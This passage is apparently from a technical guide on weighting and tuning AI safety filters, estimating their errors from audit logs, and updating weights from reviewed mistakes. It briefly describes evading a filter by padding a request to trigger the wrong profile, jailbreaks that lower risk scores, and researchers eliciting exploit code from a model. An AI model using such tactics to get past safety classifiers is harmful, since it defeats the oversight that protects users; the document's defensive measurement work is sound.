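With a threshold of 0.65 for both profiles, the filter blocks the request under the privacy profile and allows it under the dangerous-knowledge profile. Both results can be right, because the request exposes a third person's details but asks for knowledge that is not especially dangerous. The filter can misjudge a request if it applies only one profile and picks the wrong one. A request for dangerous knowledge with factors of 0.95, 0.2 and 0 scores 0.705 under its own profile, enough to block it, but only 0.23 under the privacy profile. An attacker might provoke this error by adding a few names and phone numbers. If these raised the personal-data factor to 0.5, the privacy score would be 0.53, still below the threshold.

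How often this happens depends on who or what picks the profile. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) leaves the choice to the application that calls the filter. Each request can include a threshold and a list of categories to check. Wang and Li suggest that a bank might concentrate on data leaks and fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing site might switch off the political category. This works if the application's developers know their risks and users cannot alter the settings. The suggested thresholds are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, applied to the probability the filter gives that the text is unsafe. If those probabilities are accurate, a threshold of 0.7 implies that a wrong block is worse than a miss, and even 0.3 implies that a miss is only 2.3 times as bad as a wrong block, so none of the three would suit a severe risk.

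A filter can also choose weights by the source of the text. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* describes separate profiles for the user's message, the model's final reply, a tool call that the model proposes, and the data that a tool returns. Safety from prompt injection, an attempt to slip the model new instructions, has a weight of 40 out of 100 for user messages and 60 for tool results. The higher weight makes sense because a web page or database record may contain instructions that the user never saw. The source is already available to the software, so this choice is hard to get wrong, but it cannot separate a privacy problem from a weapons problem in the same message.

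The remaining option is to apply every profile. *PGuard* (2026), a filter from Alibaba, estimates a probability for each of 29 categories of risk and flags the text if any category reaches its own threshold. This avoids selecting the wrong profile, but every added category is another chance of a wrong block. The thresholds run from 10% to 98%, and they probably do not reflect how bad each kind of error is. Under the cost rule, 98% would mean that a wrong block is 49 times as bad as a miss. For text requests in the first category on the list, the threshold is 48% in one version of the filter and 76% in another, though the harm is the same. The thresholds seem mainly to correct for differences in how each version scores, which is a legitimate use, but an operator still has to adjust them for how bad each kind of error is.

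Using a single setting for all risks can produce uneven error rates. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a collection of safety tests for different fields, reports false positive rates by type of risk. On one set of legal examples, Amazon's Bedrock filter wrongly flagged 60% of the acceptable texts in one category and none in three others. The rates are all multiples of 20%, so each category may contain only a handful of examples, and the exact figures are not very reliable. On a second legal set, the same filter's rates ranged from 0 to 40%.

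### Where the first weights come from

Before it has any reviewed errors, an operator can choose weights by judgement, make them equal, or fit them to labelled examples from elsewhere.

Expert judgement is quick and can cover risks for which no data exist, but experts can easily mix up evidence and cost. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe a system that attacks AI models to find weaknesses and then ranks them. Its score is a weighted sum of severity (0.35), extent of the damage (0.25), reproducibility (0.20) and the judge's confidence (0.20). The researchers describe these weights as one possible risk policy and suggest that a consumer product might give more weight to severity. Weights that express priorities are reasonable for ranking findings. But confidence is a matter of evidence, and this formula adds it to the other factors, whereas the cost rule multiplies probability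 by cost. A finding with almost no confidence and the highest marks for everything else would score about 4 out of 5, which puts it in the second-highest of four priority levels. If the formula multiplied by confidence, it would score close to zero.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He reviewed attempts to predict outcomes such as students' later grades and patients' psychiatric diagnoses. Scores that put the factors on a common scale and weighted them equally generally predicted better than experts did, and often did about as well on new cases as scores with fitted weights. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing relevant factors but bad at combining them. Equal weights also avoid the problem of fitting weights to chance patterns in the sample, which is especially likely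 when the sample is small.

The exact weights often matter little. Suppose the best weights for two standardised factors are 0.8 and 0.2, but the operator uses 0.5 for each. If the factors have a correlation of 0.5, the operator's score has a correlation of 0.94 with the best score. This drops to 0.86 if the factors are uncorrelated, and to 0.69 if their correlation is −0.5. Equal weights are therefore a good first choice for detectors that measure the same thing about equally well, as the near-equal weights in *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggest.

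Equal weights are a worse choice for a general filter. Dawes's argument assumes that the direction of each factor's effect is known, but in the conversations that Mishra and colleagues tested, the disclosure factor pointed the wrong way for facts about a person. Detectors for separate harms are often nearly uncorrelated, and averaging them hides a single high reading. A high correlation across all requests is also weak evidence of accuracy in the top few thousandths of the ranking, where a filter makes its decisions. The outcomes Dawes studied were mostly far more common than one in a thousand.

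Fitting the weights, usually with logistic regression, avoids these problems if there are enough labelled violations, but enough are hard to collect when each type of risk has its own profile. A reviewer who opens 100 blocked requests in the running example finds about 27 violations. Across ten types of risk, that averages fewer than three each, far too few to fit even three weights and a constant. An operator will have to base the first profiles for rare and severe risks on judgement or invented examples, but can fit the profiles for common risks much sooner.

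### Vendors' default weights

Many operators will simply keep the weights that come with the product. KalGuard's *Prompt Firewall*, the documentation of a filter for AI agents, gives this default formula:

risk score = 0.4 × injection + 0.3 × harmful content + 0.2 × personal data + 0.1 × abnormality

The filter removes suspect passages from a request at a risk score of 0.5 and blocks the request at 0.8. Neither the documentation nor the description of the core software package gives test results, data or reasoning for these numbers.

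With the default weights, the filter blocks almost nothing on its risk score alone. An injection attempt with the maximum score of 1 and no other warning signs gets a risk score of 0.4, so the filter passes it on unchanged. A request that promotes violence gets a harmful-content score of 0.9 by default and a risk score of 0.27. Injection and harmful content at their maximum together reach only 0.7, so the filter can block a request only if both are high and a third factor adds to the score. Customers can change the weights and add policy rules.

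KalGuard's example code, published with the package, uses a blocking threshold of 70, apparently on a scale of 0 to 100. Its sample request is a plain injection attempt, which could score at most 50 under the documented weights, even if the filter also found it highly abnormal. The code may use a different formula from the documentation. An operator who copied a threshold between the two could end up blocking nothing or nearly everything.

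Cloudera gives no evidence for its defaults either, but they pass the same check. Its scores run the other way, with 100 as the safest, and the filter blocks anything below a threshold of 70 to 75. It blocks a user message that fails completely on injection but is otherwise perfect, which scores 60, and one that fails only on jailbreaking, which scores 65. A message that is only off-topic scores 75 and passes. The effect of a partial failure depends on the profile. Half marks for injection leave a user message at 80 but a tool result at 70, which is on the borderline. These weights may be far from the best, but each safety criterion can at least trigger a block by itself. An operator can check any weighted average within minutes by setting one factor at a time to its worst value and seeing whether the filter blocks the request.

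### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic has described a threshold policy that depends on the type of risk. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter to block some requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, as it does when a filter's threshold is close to the base rate. Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It expected the extra false positives to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

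In a later post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, moving stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
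| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin will cause some wrong blocks |

The categories correspond fairly closely to how much harm a missed violation would cause. Finding a software flaw is high-risk if only Fable 5 could find it and low-risk if many other models could, because blocking then prevents much less harm. For the high-risk category, the decision depends heavily on who is asking. The company released Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Vetting makes a violation less likely, so the same request can fall below the threshold for a vetted user and above it for an anonymous one.

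The margin also protects against jailbreaks, which are attempts to lower the probability that the cost rule takes as given. With a wide margin, a jailbreak that lowers a request's score slightly gets the attacker only material that was probably harmless anyway. The attacker would need a larger shift to reach dangerous material.

Fable 5 sends blocked requests to the weaker model Opus 4.8. This makes a wrong block less bad for the user, which justifies a lower threshold. If rerouting is a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal and still prevents the harm, a threshold of 2% should fall to 0.4%.

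An episode in June 2026 showed that a miss can have consequences far beyond the direct harm. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. In Anthropic's tests, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. By that account, the miss did almost no direct harm. But the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

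Anthropic gives no false positive rate for the margin in either post, so outsiders cannot work out the cost ratio it implies. The margin can shrink or grow. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic has since changed its biology classifier to block many fewer benign requests.

### Meta's higher thresholds

Meta moved in the other direction in 2025, though its system is far larger and moderates posts rather than requests to a model. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes the change. The company had estimated that one or two in ten of the millions of items it removed each day in December 2024 were mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. In January it announced that it would focus its own searches on illegal and severe violations and rely more on user reports for less severe ones. It also raised the thresholds of its automated systems,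 required several layers of review for some removals, and switched off systems that made too many mistakes. This broadly follows the cost rule, since a less severe violation justifies a higher threshold, but Meta did not publish the thresholds or how they vary with severity.

The table shows the error figures that Meta published afterwards, alongside the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook (the share of content views that contain it).

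| Period | Errors | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10–20% of removals possibly wrong | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | False positives briefly more than doubled because of a bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

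According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), mistakes in the US fell by more than 75%. This is weak evidence of better decisions because, as Social Media Today pointed out, a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes anyway. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter. If all removals had halved and precision had stayed the same, mistakes would have halved too.

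Precision is a better measure because a fall in the total does not by itself improve it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global figures, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave the latest. Compared with the 80–90% implied for December 2024, these figures suggest a real but moderate improvement, though the early estimate may not cover the same removals. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company calculates precision by reviewing samples of content it has acted on, so the measure does not count violations that the higher thresholds let through.

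Prevalence should reveal those, and for violent content it roughly tripled. It is unclear how much of this is due to the thresholds. Meta attributed the rise in early 2025 to more sharing of such content and partly to its own work to reduce mistakes. It attributed the third-quarter increase largely to changes in how reviewers label the samples, and the 2026 increase to real-world events. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next report on, which makes the latest figure harder to compare with earlier ones. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose only from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, and most other types of violation stayed about level. SMEX, a digital rights group, doubts that even these rates were stable, because the January changes also affected how Meta assesses and reports violations such as hate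 speech.

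## Keeping an audit log from which errors can be counted

Unlike Meta's precision figures, a count of both kinds of error requires reviewing allowed requests as well as blocked ones. The operator must also know how many logged requests each reviewed request represents. This information has to come from the audit log, and some of it can't be recovered later if the filter doesn't record it at the time.

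### What an entry should hold

A log entry for the earlier question about getting into a home router might look like this:

| Field | Example | What the operator needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Every factor's value | Hacking 0.6, jailbreak 0.1, personal data 0 | Working out the score under other weights |
| Detector versions | Hacking detector, version 12 | Telling a change in traffic from a change in a detector |
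| Weights and thresholds in force | Weight profile, version 31 | Finding out whether a detector or a weight caused an error |
| Policy version | Version 7 | Judging the request by the rules of the day |
| Risk score and action | 0.55, warned | Sorting requests into bands and counting decisions |
| Chance of review | 5% | Working out how many requests this one stands for |

Low factor values matter as much as high ones because new weights apply to all of them. A sample log entry in the documentation of llmshieldr, a software package that checks prompts and replies, would be of little use for retuning. It gives a risk score of 0.3, the policy name and the one rule that matched, which looks for email addresses. It omits version numbers, the checks that found nothing and the probability that the entry would be selected for review.

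The log also has gaps where a detector did not run. Anthropic's two-stage filter sends only about 5.5% of exchanges to its second detector, so the rest have no second score to log. An operator can fill such gaps by running every detector on a small random share of traffic and recording the results without acting on them.

Some requests have no score. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses for its customer-facing AI agents, whose model never reads the 2.1% of prompts that exceed a length limit. Unscored requests need their own place in the sampling plan, or nobody will review them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple solution at Pinterest, which estimates each day what share of views goes to posts that violate a policy.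 A post without a risk score gets a stand-in, such as the day's median, so that it can still enter the sample.

Operators are most likely to leave out the field that records a request's chance of review. The inverse of this chance is the sampling weight, the number of logged requests that one reviewed request stands for, so a request with a 5% chance of review stands for 20. The filter should record the chance when it draws the sample, because the scores and review budget that determine it will change. Pinterest keeps this information for every sampled post, along with the versions of the policy, prompt and model that produced each label. It also stores how each post's views divide among countries and parts of the site, so that one sample can give separate estimates for many groups. A filter's operator could likewise estimate recall separately for each language and type of risk, to find any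 where it is unusually low.

### What privacy and retention limits remove

Reviewers usually need the text of a request to judge it, but that text is the most sensitive part of the log. Uber keeps raw prompts and replies out of its routine metrics. According to Pal and colleagues, it retains text only for a sample, trims or redacts it, restricts access and deletes it after a limited period. Redaction can remove evidence a reviewer needs. In the sample entry from llmshieldr, a placeholder replaces the text that the filter identified as an email address, so a reviewer cannot check whether the filter was right.

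Retention rules can also treat blocked and allowed requests differently. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a consumer's deleted chats from its storage within 30 days. If its automated systems flag a chat as a violation, it can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. A sample of old traffic kept under such rules will over-represent flagged chats. If people who got harmful help are more likely to delete the chat, the sample will also contain too few misses. Sampling weights cannot correct for this, because the deleted requests had no chance of selection. The best protection is to draw and review the sample soon after the requests arrive. Where the rules permit, the operator can then keep the factor values and the reviewers' labels after deleting the text.

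Some business customers want no data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* announced that, from 9 June 2026, the company would keep prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days to support safety work. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic reversed this policy less than three months after launching those models. A month before the reversal, OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts and outputs. Under such a system, an automated reviewer may be the only one that ever reads an allowed request, so its mistakes matter much more.

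### Why false positives surface and misses do not

Complaints reveal wrong blocks but rarely reveal misses. Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, points out in its guide *What are LLM guardrails?* (2026) that reviews of blocked requests have the same gap. An operator who reviewed only blocked requests would find no misses and could wrongly conclude that recall was 100%.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when patients with a positive test are more likely to get the definitive examination that shows whether the test was right. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

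| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But only one in ten patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so the five cancers found in that group represent 50. The 50 found in patients with an abnormal scan represent 67. Recall is therefore about 67 ÷ 117, or 57%. The same correction raises the share of healthy patients with a normal scan from 58% to 91%, so the uncorrected figures overstate the scan's sensitivity and understate its specificity.

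This correction, from the statisticians Begg and Greenes, assumes that only the test result influenced who had a biopsy. Random samples of blocked and allowed requests meet that condition, but appeals do not, because people who appeal are probably not typical of everyone the filter blocks.

Researchers who study automated decisions call a similar difficulty the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that person. D'Amour (2025) writes more generally in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions the system is meant to improve. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the decision-maker learns the correct label only when a score reaches a threshold, as does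 an operator who reviews only blocked requests.

Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but a filter's operator can fill in some missing outcomes with extra work, because a reviewer can read a request that the filter allowed. If the filter blocked a request before it reached the model, the model's reply is still unknown. The model might have refused anyway, so reviewers who want to know how much harm a block prevented would have to run the request through the model offline.

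A filter's block rate and its disagreements with a newer version can be measured without review, but Pal and colleagues warn that neither is an estimate of the filter's error rates. Both can only help reviewers decide where to look for errors.

### A sample by score band

Suppose the operator in the running example splits a day's requests into three bands by risk score and has reviewers read a random sample from each.

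| Band | Requests | Reviewed | Errors found | Sampling weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 3,000 | 300 | 220 false positives | 10 | 2,200 |
| Allowed, just under the threshold | 20,000 | 1,000 | 8 misses | 20 | 160 |
| Allowed, lower scores | 977,000 | 2,000 | None | 488.5 | 0 |

The remaining 80 blocked requests in the sample were blocked correctly and represent 800 correct blocks. Estimated recall is therefore 800 ÷ (800 + 160), or 83%.

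Rates calculated from the raw counts would be misleading. With 80 correct blocks and 8 misses, recall would appear to be 91%. The false positive rate would appear to be 6.8% (220 of the 3,212 acceptable requests that the reviewers read), while the true rate is 0.22%. The raw counts also contain 27.5 false positives for every miss, about twice the weighted ratio. Anyone who later fits new scoring weights to the reviewed requests must therefore also use the sampling weights.

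Sampling by score band finds far more violations than sampling all traffic at random, since a random sample of 3,300 requests from the whole day would contain only about three. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compares the two methods for a model that finds passages on topics such as wages. Taking 60 passages from each of ten score bands and reweighting them gave almost the same average recall estimate as random sampling, about 95%, but reduced the variation between estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

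### The misses nobody found

The lowest band may still contain misses even if 2,000 reviews find none. If a share p of the band were misses, the chance of finding none in n reviews would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. *Missing data as data* calls this the rule of three and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Under the rule, if an event does not occur in n cases, a 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3 ÷ n.

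For 2,000 reviews, the upper limit is 0.15%, or about 1,466 of the 977,000 requests. With that many extra misses, recall would be 800 ÷ 2,426, or 33%, so the sample is compatible with a recall anywhere from 33% to 83%. Chance variation in the other bands widens this range, since the eight misses just under the threshold could plausibly represent anywhere from 70 to 315 misses.

In the running example, the filter misses 200 violations a day. If 160 of them are just under the threshold, the other 40 are in the lowest band, and a sample of 2,000 requests from that band has only an 8% chance of including any of them. To show that recall is at least 75%, reviewers would have to read about 27,500 requests from the lowest band and find no misses, assuming the other estimates stay the same.

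The rule also assumes that reviewers would recognise a miss if they saw one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects when it reports none. The same question applies to reviewers who have read hundreds of harmless requests in a row.

Corrected estimates are also unstable when reviewers find only a few misses. In the cancer example, finding two missed cancers instead of five would raise corrected recall from 57% to 77%, finding one would raise it to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and reported 100% after the correction. A single missed case would have reduced that figure to 70%. An operator should therefore report the range and never report a recall of 100% just because a small sample contained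 no misses.

Even a well-planned review may not find enough violations. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an automated scanner for AI agent transcripts. For each benchmark, the team aimed to review 25 flagged transcripts and 25 unflagged ones. They struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their recall estimates had wide confidence intervals.

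### Giving risky requests a higher chance of review

Instead of using a few bands, an operator can let the chance of review rise smoothly with the risk score. Pinterest does this with a formula that also takes account of how many people saw a post. Without that part, it becomes:

chance of review ∝ sᵞ + ε

Here, s is the risk score, γ sets how strongly the sample favours high scores, and ε is a small constant that gives every item some chance of selection. Pinterest uses a γ of 1. This raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 over a year of daily runs in three policy areas.

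Raising γ helps only up to a point. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At a γ of 4, however, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. With a high γ, a low-scoring violation is very unlikely to be sampled but gets a very large sampling weight if it is, so a few such items can dominate the estimate. The team recommends using the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

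A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the recorded chances of sampling each request are correct. When the researchers severely degraded the score in their simulation, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the estimate, while the confidence interval became 63% wider. The loss of precision matters for a filter because its worst misses are the requests it scores as harmless, and sampling by its own score will rarely find them. A score from a different detector would be a useful second guide for sampling.

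An operator can also combine the two methods. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide traffic into bands, allot reviews to each band in proportion to its size, and favour risky cases within each band. When they used 100 labels to estimate the error rate of a model that reads handwritten digits, the average squared error was about a ninth of that from random sampling. On breast cancer data, the combination did 1.65 times as well as random sampling, while sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling. On a second set of digits, however, sampling by score alone did better than the combination. Allotting reviews by size would give the blocked requests in the running example only about 10 of 3,300 reviews, too few to measure precision, so an operator would have to set that band's share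 separately.

### When reviewers are wrong

The sampling weight multiplies a reviewer's mistake. If a reviewer wrongly labels one acceptable request in the lowest band as a miss, the estimated number of misses rises by about 490 and estimated recall falls from 83% to 55%. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss in that band.

People also disagree about borderline cases. Pinterest compares its AI labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers, and Dobi and colleagues report that even this majority differs measurably from a single review. Policy experts who examined the AI's false positives found that most were close to the policy line and few were plainly harmless. A filter's log is likely to show the same pattern. If a second reviewer rejected two of the eight misses just under the threshold, the estimate for that band would fall from 160 to 120. Recording both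 reviewers' labels lets readers of the log see this uncertainty.

Appeals need separate treatment because users choose whether to appeal, and some may do so dishonestly. An appealed request therefore has no known chance of review and no valid sampling weight. If 100 of the 3,000 blocked users appealed and 90 were right, that would not show that 90% of all blocks were wrong. User reports are also a poor measure of misses. At Pinterest, confirmed reports correlate only weakly with the measured share of views that went to violating content. Appeals and reports are still useful examples of errors.

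Reviewers should also apply the same standard to every band, ideally without seeing the filter's decision, which Uber hides from its AI reviewer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that giving patients who test positive a better follow-up examination than other patients get can make a test look better than it is on both measures. An operator would risk the same bias by having policy experts read the blocked requests and a cheap AI model read the allowed ones.

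AI reviewers cost little. Pinterest reports that labelling with a language model cut its costs more than tenfold, and its system handles over a million items a day, enough to cover all the traffic in the running example. But an AI reviewer that wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable requests would raise about 9,770 false alarms in the lowest band, which contains only 40 real misses. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the AI's flags across all traffic would be wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping recall above a minimum.

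### Correcting an AI reviewer's count

If the operator knows how often the AI reviewer errs, it can correct the total. Let r be the share of violations that the reviewer flags and f the share of acceptable requests that it flags. Then:

flagged share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978:

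true share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (r − f)

Suppose r is 90% and f is 1%. In the lowest band, the reviewer would flag 36 of the 40 misses and about 9,770 acceptable requests, and the formula would correctly estimate 40 misses from the total. But the estimate depends heavily on f. If the operator assumed f was 1%, the formula would give about 1,140 misses if the real figure was 1.1%, and a negative number if it was 0.9%.

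Estimating f to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 human-labeled acceptable requests. Without any AI reviewer, people could show a recall of at least 75% with fewer reviews, 27,500. For violations this rare, the correction helps little unless f is far below 1%.

The correction works better where violations are more common. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected figure that includes the uncertainty in r and f, and show how to divide a limited number of human labels between estimating r and estimating f. When violations are rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from f, so most labels should go to acceptable requests.

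An alternative called prediction-powered inference does not estimate r and f separately. People label a small random sample that the AI reviewer has also labelled, and the difference between the two rates in the sample corrects the AI's rate for the rest:

estimate = AI's rate on the rest − (AI's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this gives estimates that vary less than those from the Rogan–Gladen correction. A refined version multiplies the AI's contribution by a number λ, which is close to 0 when the AI's labels add little information.

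Their formulas give the benefit of adding an AI reviewer in the running example, again with r at 90% and f at 1%. Just under the threshold, where 0.8% of requests are misses, the best λ is about 0.4. Adding AI labels for all 20,000 requests would make the 1,000 human reviews as informative as about 1,550 without them. In the lowest band, the AI reviewer's false alarms vastly outnumber the real misses, so the method gives its labels almost no weight. The best λ there is about 0.004, and the labels would reduce the variance by only 0.3%.

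Prediction-powered inference also needs the human-labelled requests to be a random sample of the same traffic. But Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid when the human-labelled set has a different mix of cases, provided that the reviewer's error rates depend only on whether a case is a violation. That condition can easily fail, because a reviewer will probably raise more false alarms just under the threshold than among plainly harmless requests. A value of f from one band may therefore be badly wrong for another.

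Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure when AI reviewers marked two language models' answers to biology questions. The paper measures reviewer quality as r − f, which is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for a useless one. One reviewer scored 0.38 on the first model's answers but only 0.09 on the second's. Applying the same correction to both models could lead to the confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Fiedler advises measuring the reviewer's quality separately for each model before sharing a correction. Pinterest takes a similar precaution by estimating r and f from a random part of the daily sample.

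In the lowest band, an AI reviewer is more useful for finding misses than for counting them. Of its roughly 9,800 flags, 36 would be real misses, so people who read 1,000 of the flagged requests would find three or four. If they read 1,000 requests chosen at random from the whole band, they would have only a 4% chance of finding even one. The flagged requests then become a separate band with its own sampling weight. The unflagged requests still need a random sample, and the rule of three applies to them as before.

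## Updating the weights from reviewed errors

Once reviewers have labelled a sample of the log, the operator can use their labels to correct the weights. The best-documented precedent is SpamAssassin, a free spam filter whose developers have recalculated its weights from hand-sorted mail for more than twenty years. They have published the method, the limits they set and some of the failures.

### SpamAssassin's rescoring

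SpamAssassin has hundreds of rules, each with a score. The filter adds up the scores of the rules that match an email and marks the email as spam if the total reaches 5.0. Each rule is therefore a factor with a value of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't, and its score is the factor's weight.

SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes how the project sets its rule scores. About 15 volunteers, including the developers, sort their own mail into spam and legitimate messages, run every rule over it and send in the logs, which together cover about 1 million messages. The project then closes submissions so that the data can't change halfway through, calculates new scores and puts them to a vote.

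The calculation originally took several hours, because it used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best of many candidate sets of scores. Stern (2004), in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, describes a replacement that needed about 15 seconds. It is a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, and it computes the following for each message:

f = bias + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

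y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

Here x is 1 for a rule that matched and 0 for one that didn't, and y is the estimated probability of spam. The program then adjusts the weight of every matching rule:

change in weight = learning rate × y(1 − y) × (label − y) ÷ (number of matches + 1)

The label is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, so spam pushes the weights up and legitimate mail pushes them down. The learning rate sets the size of each step. The division at the end stops a message that matched thirty rules from moving the total much further than a message that matched three. By default the program goes through all the messages 15 times in random order, then converts each weight to a score:

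score = −5 × weight ÷ bias

If the bias is −4, a weight of 2 becomes a score of 2.5. The weights of the matching rules must add up to 4 to cancel the bias, and their scores then add up to 5.

To reduce false positives, Stern's program adds copies of legitimate messages to the data. By default, the number of copies is 1 plus twice the number of rules the message matched. A legitimate newsletter that matched ten rules gets 21 copies, while a plain note that matched none gets one. The legitimate mail that looks most like spam therefore has the most influence on the weights. According to a comment in SpamAssassin's score file, the target is roughly one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages. At that rate, the filter in the running example would wrongly block 400 requests a day instead of 2,200.

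The developers also restrict what the calculation may do. In the version that SpamAssassin's draft for a public rescoring contest describes, it could adjust 590 rules and had to leave 70 alone. The adjustable scores had four limits:

| Limit | Reason |
|---|---|
| A rule that detects spam must score above 0, and one that detects legitimate mail below 0 | Spammers would deliberately trigger a spam rule with a negative score |
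| No rule may score above 5.0 | One match should not condemn a message |
| A rule's maximum score depends on how reliably its matches are spam | A rule that often matches legitimate mail should not count heavily |
| A rule that matches fewer than 0.01% of messages scores 0 | There is too little data to estimate its score |

Fixed scores include +100 for senders a user has blocked and −100 for senders a user has approved. These two are fixed because a statistical fit shouldn't override the user's explicit choice.

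A request filter could adopt the sign limit unchanged, but the limit on rare rules would be dangerous without exceptions. In the running example, it would switch off any detector that fires on fewer than 100 requests a day, even one that catches nearly every request about weapons. When SpamAssassin's developers need a rare rule, they set a fixed score for it by hand, which would work here too. The ban on single-rule decisions also conflicts with hard blocks, which must be able to block a request based on one factor alone.

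### One correction, step by step

A filter that adds up weighted factors can learn from a single mistake in much the same way. The usual update for logistic regression is:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (label − p) × factor

The bias changes by the same formula with a factor of 1. Suppose the bias is −4, the three weights are 4, 3 and 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and the filter blocks at a score of 0 or more, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. It blocks an acceptable request with factors 0.9, 0.3 and 0:

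score = −4 + 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0 = 0.5

This score corresponds to a probability p of 0.62. The correct label is 0, so the error is −0.62 and the basic step is half of that, −0.31. The bias falls to −4.31. The first weight falls by 0.31 × 0.9 to 3.72, and the second by 0.31 × 0.3 to 2.91. The third stays at 1, because its factor was 0. The request now scores −0.09 and passes.

The correction also affects requests that nobody reviewed. A violating request with factors 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 used to score 0.2, enough to block it. It now scores −0.36 and passes too. Suppose a reviewer happens to find this miss and the operator applies the same update again:

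| | Original score | After correcting the wrong block | After correcting the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable request (0.9, 0.3, 0) | 0.5 | −0.09 | 0.44 |
| Violating request (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.2 | −0.36 | 0.15 |

Both requests are blocked again. The outcome depends on which error came last. That will usually be a wrong block, because reviewers find far more wrong blocks than misses.

More than half of the first correction came from the bias, which lowers the score of every request by 0.31. As a side effect, the first detector can no longer block a request by itself. A factor of 1 from that detector gave a score of exactly 0 under the original weights, which was enough to block the request, but it gives −0.59 after one correction.

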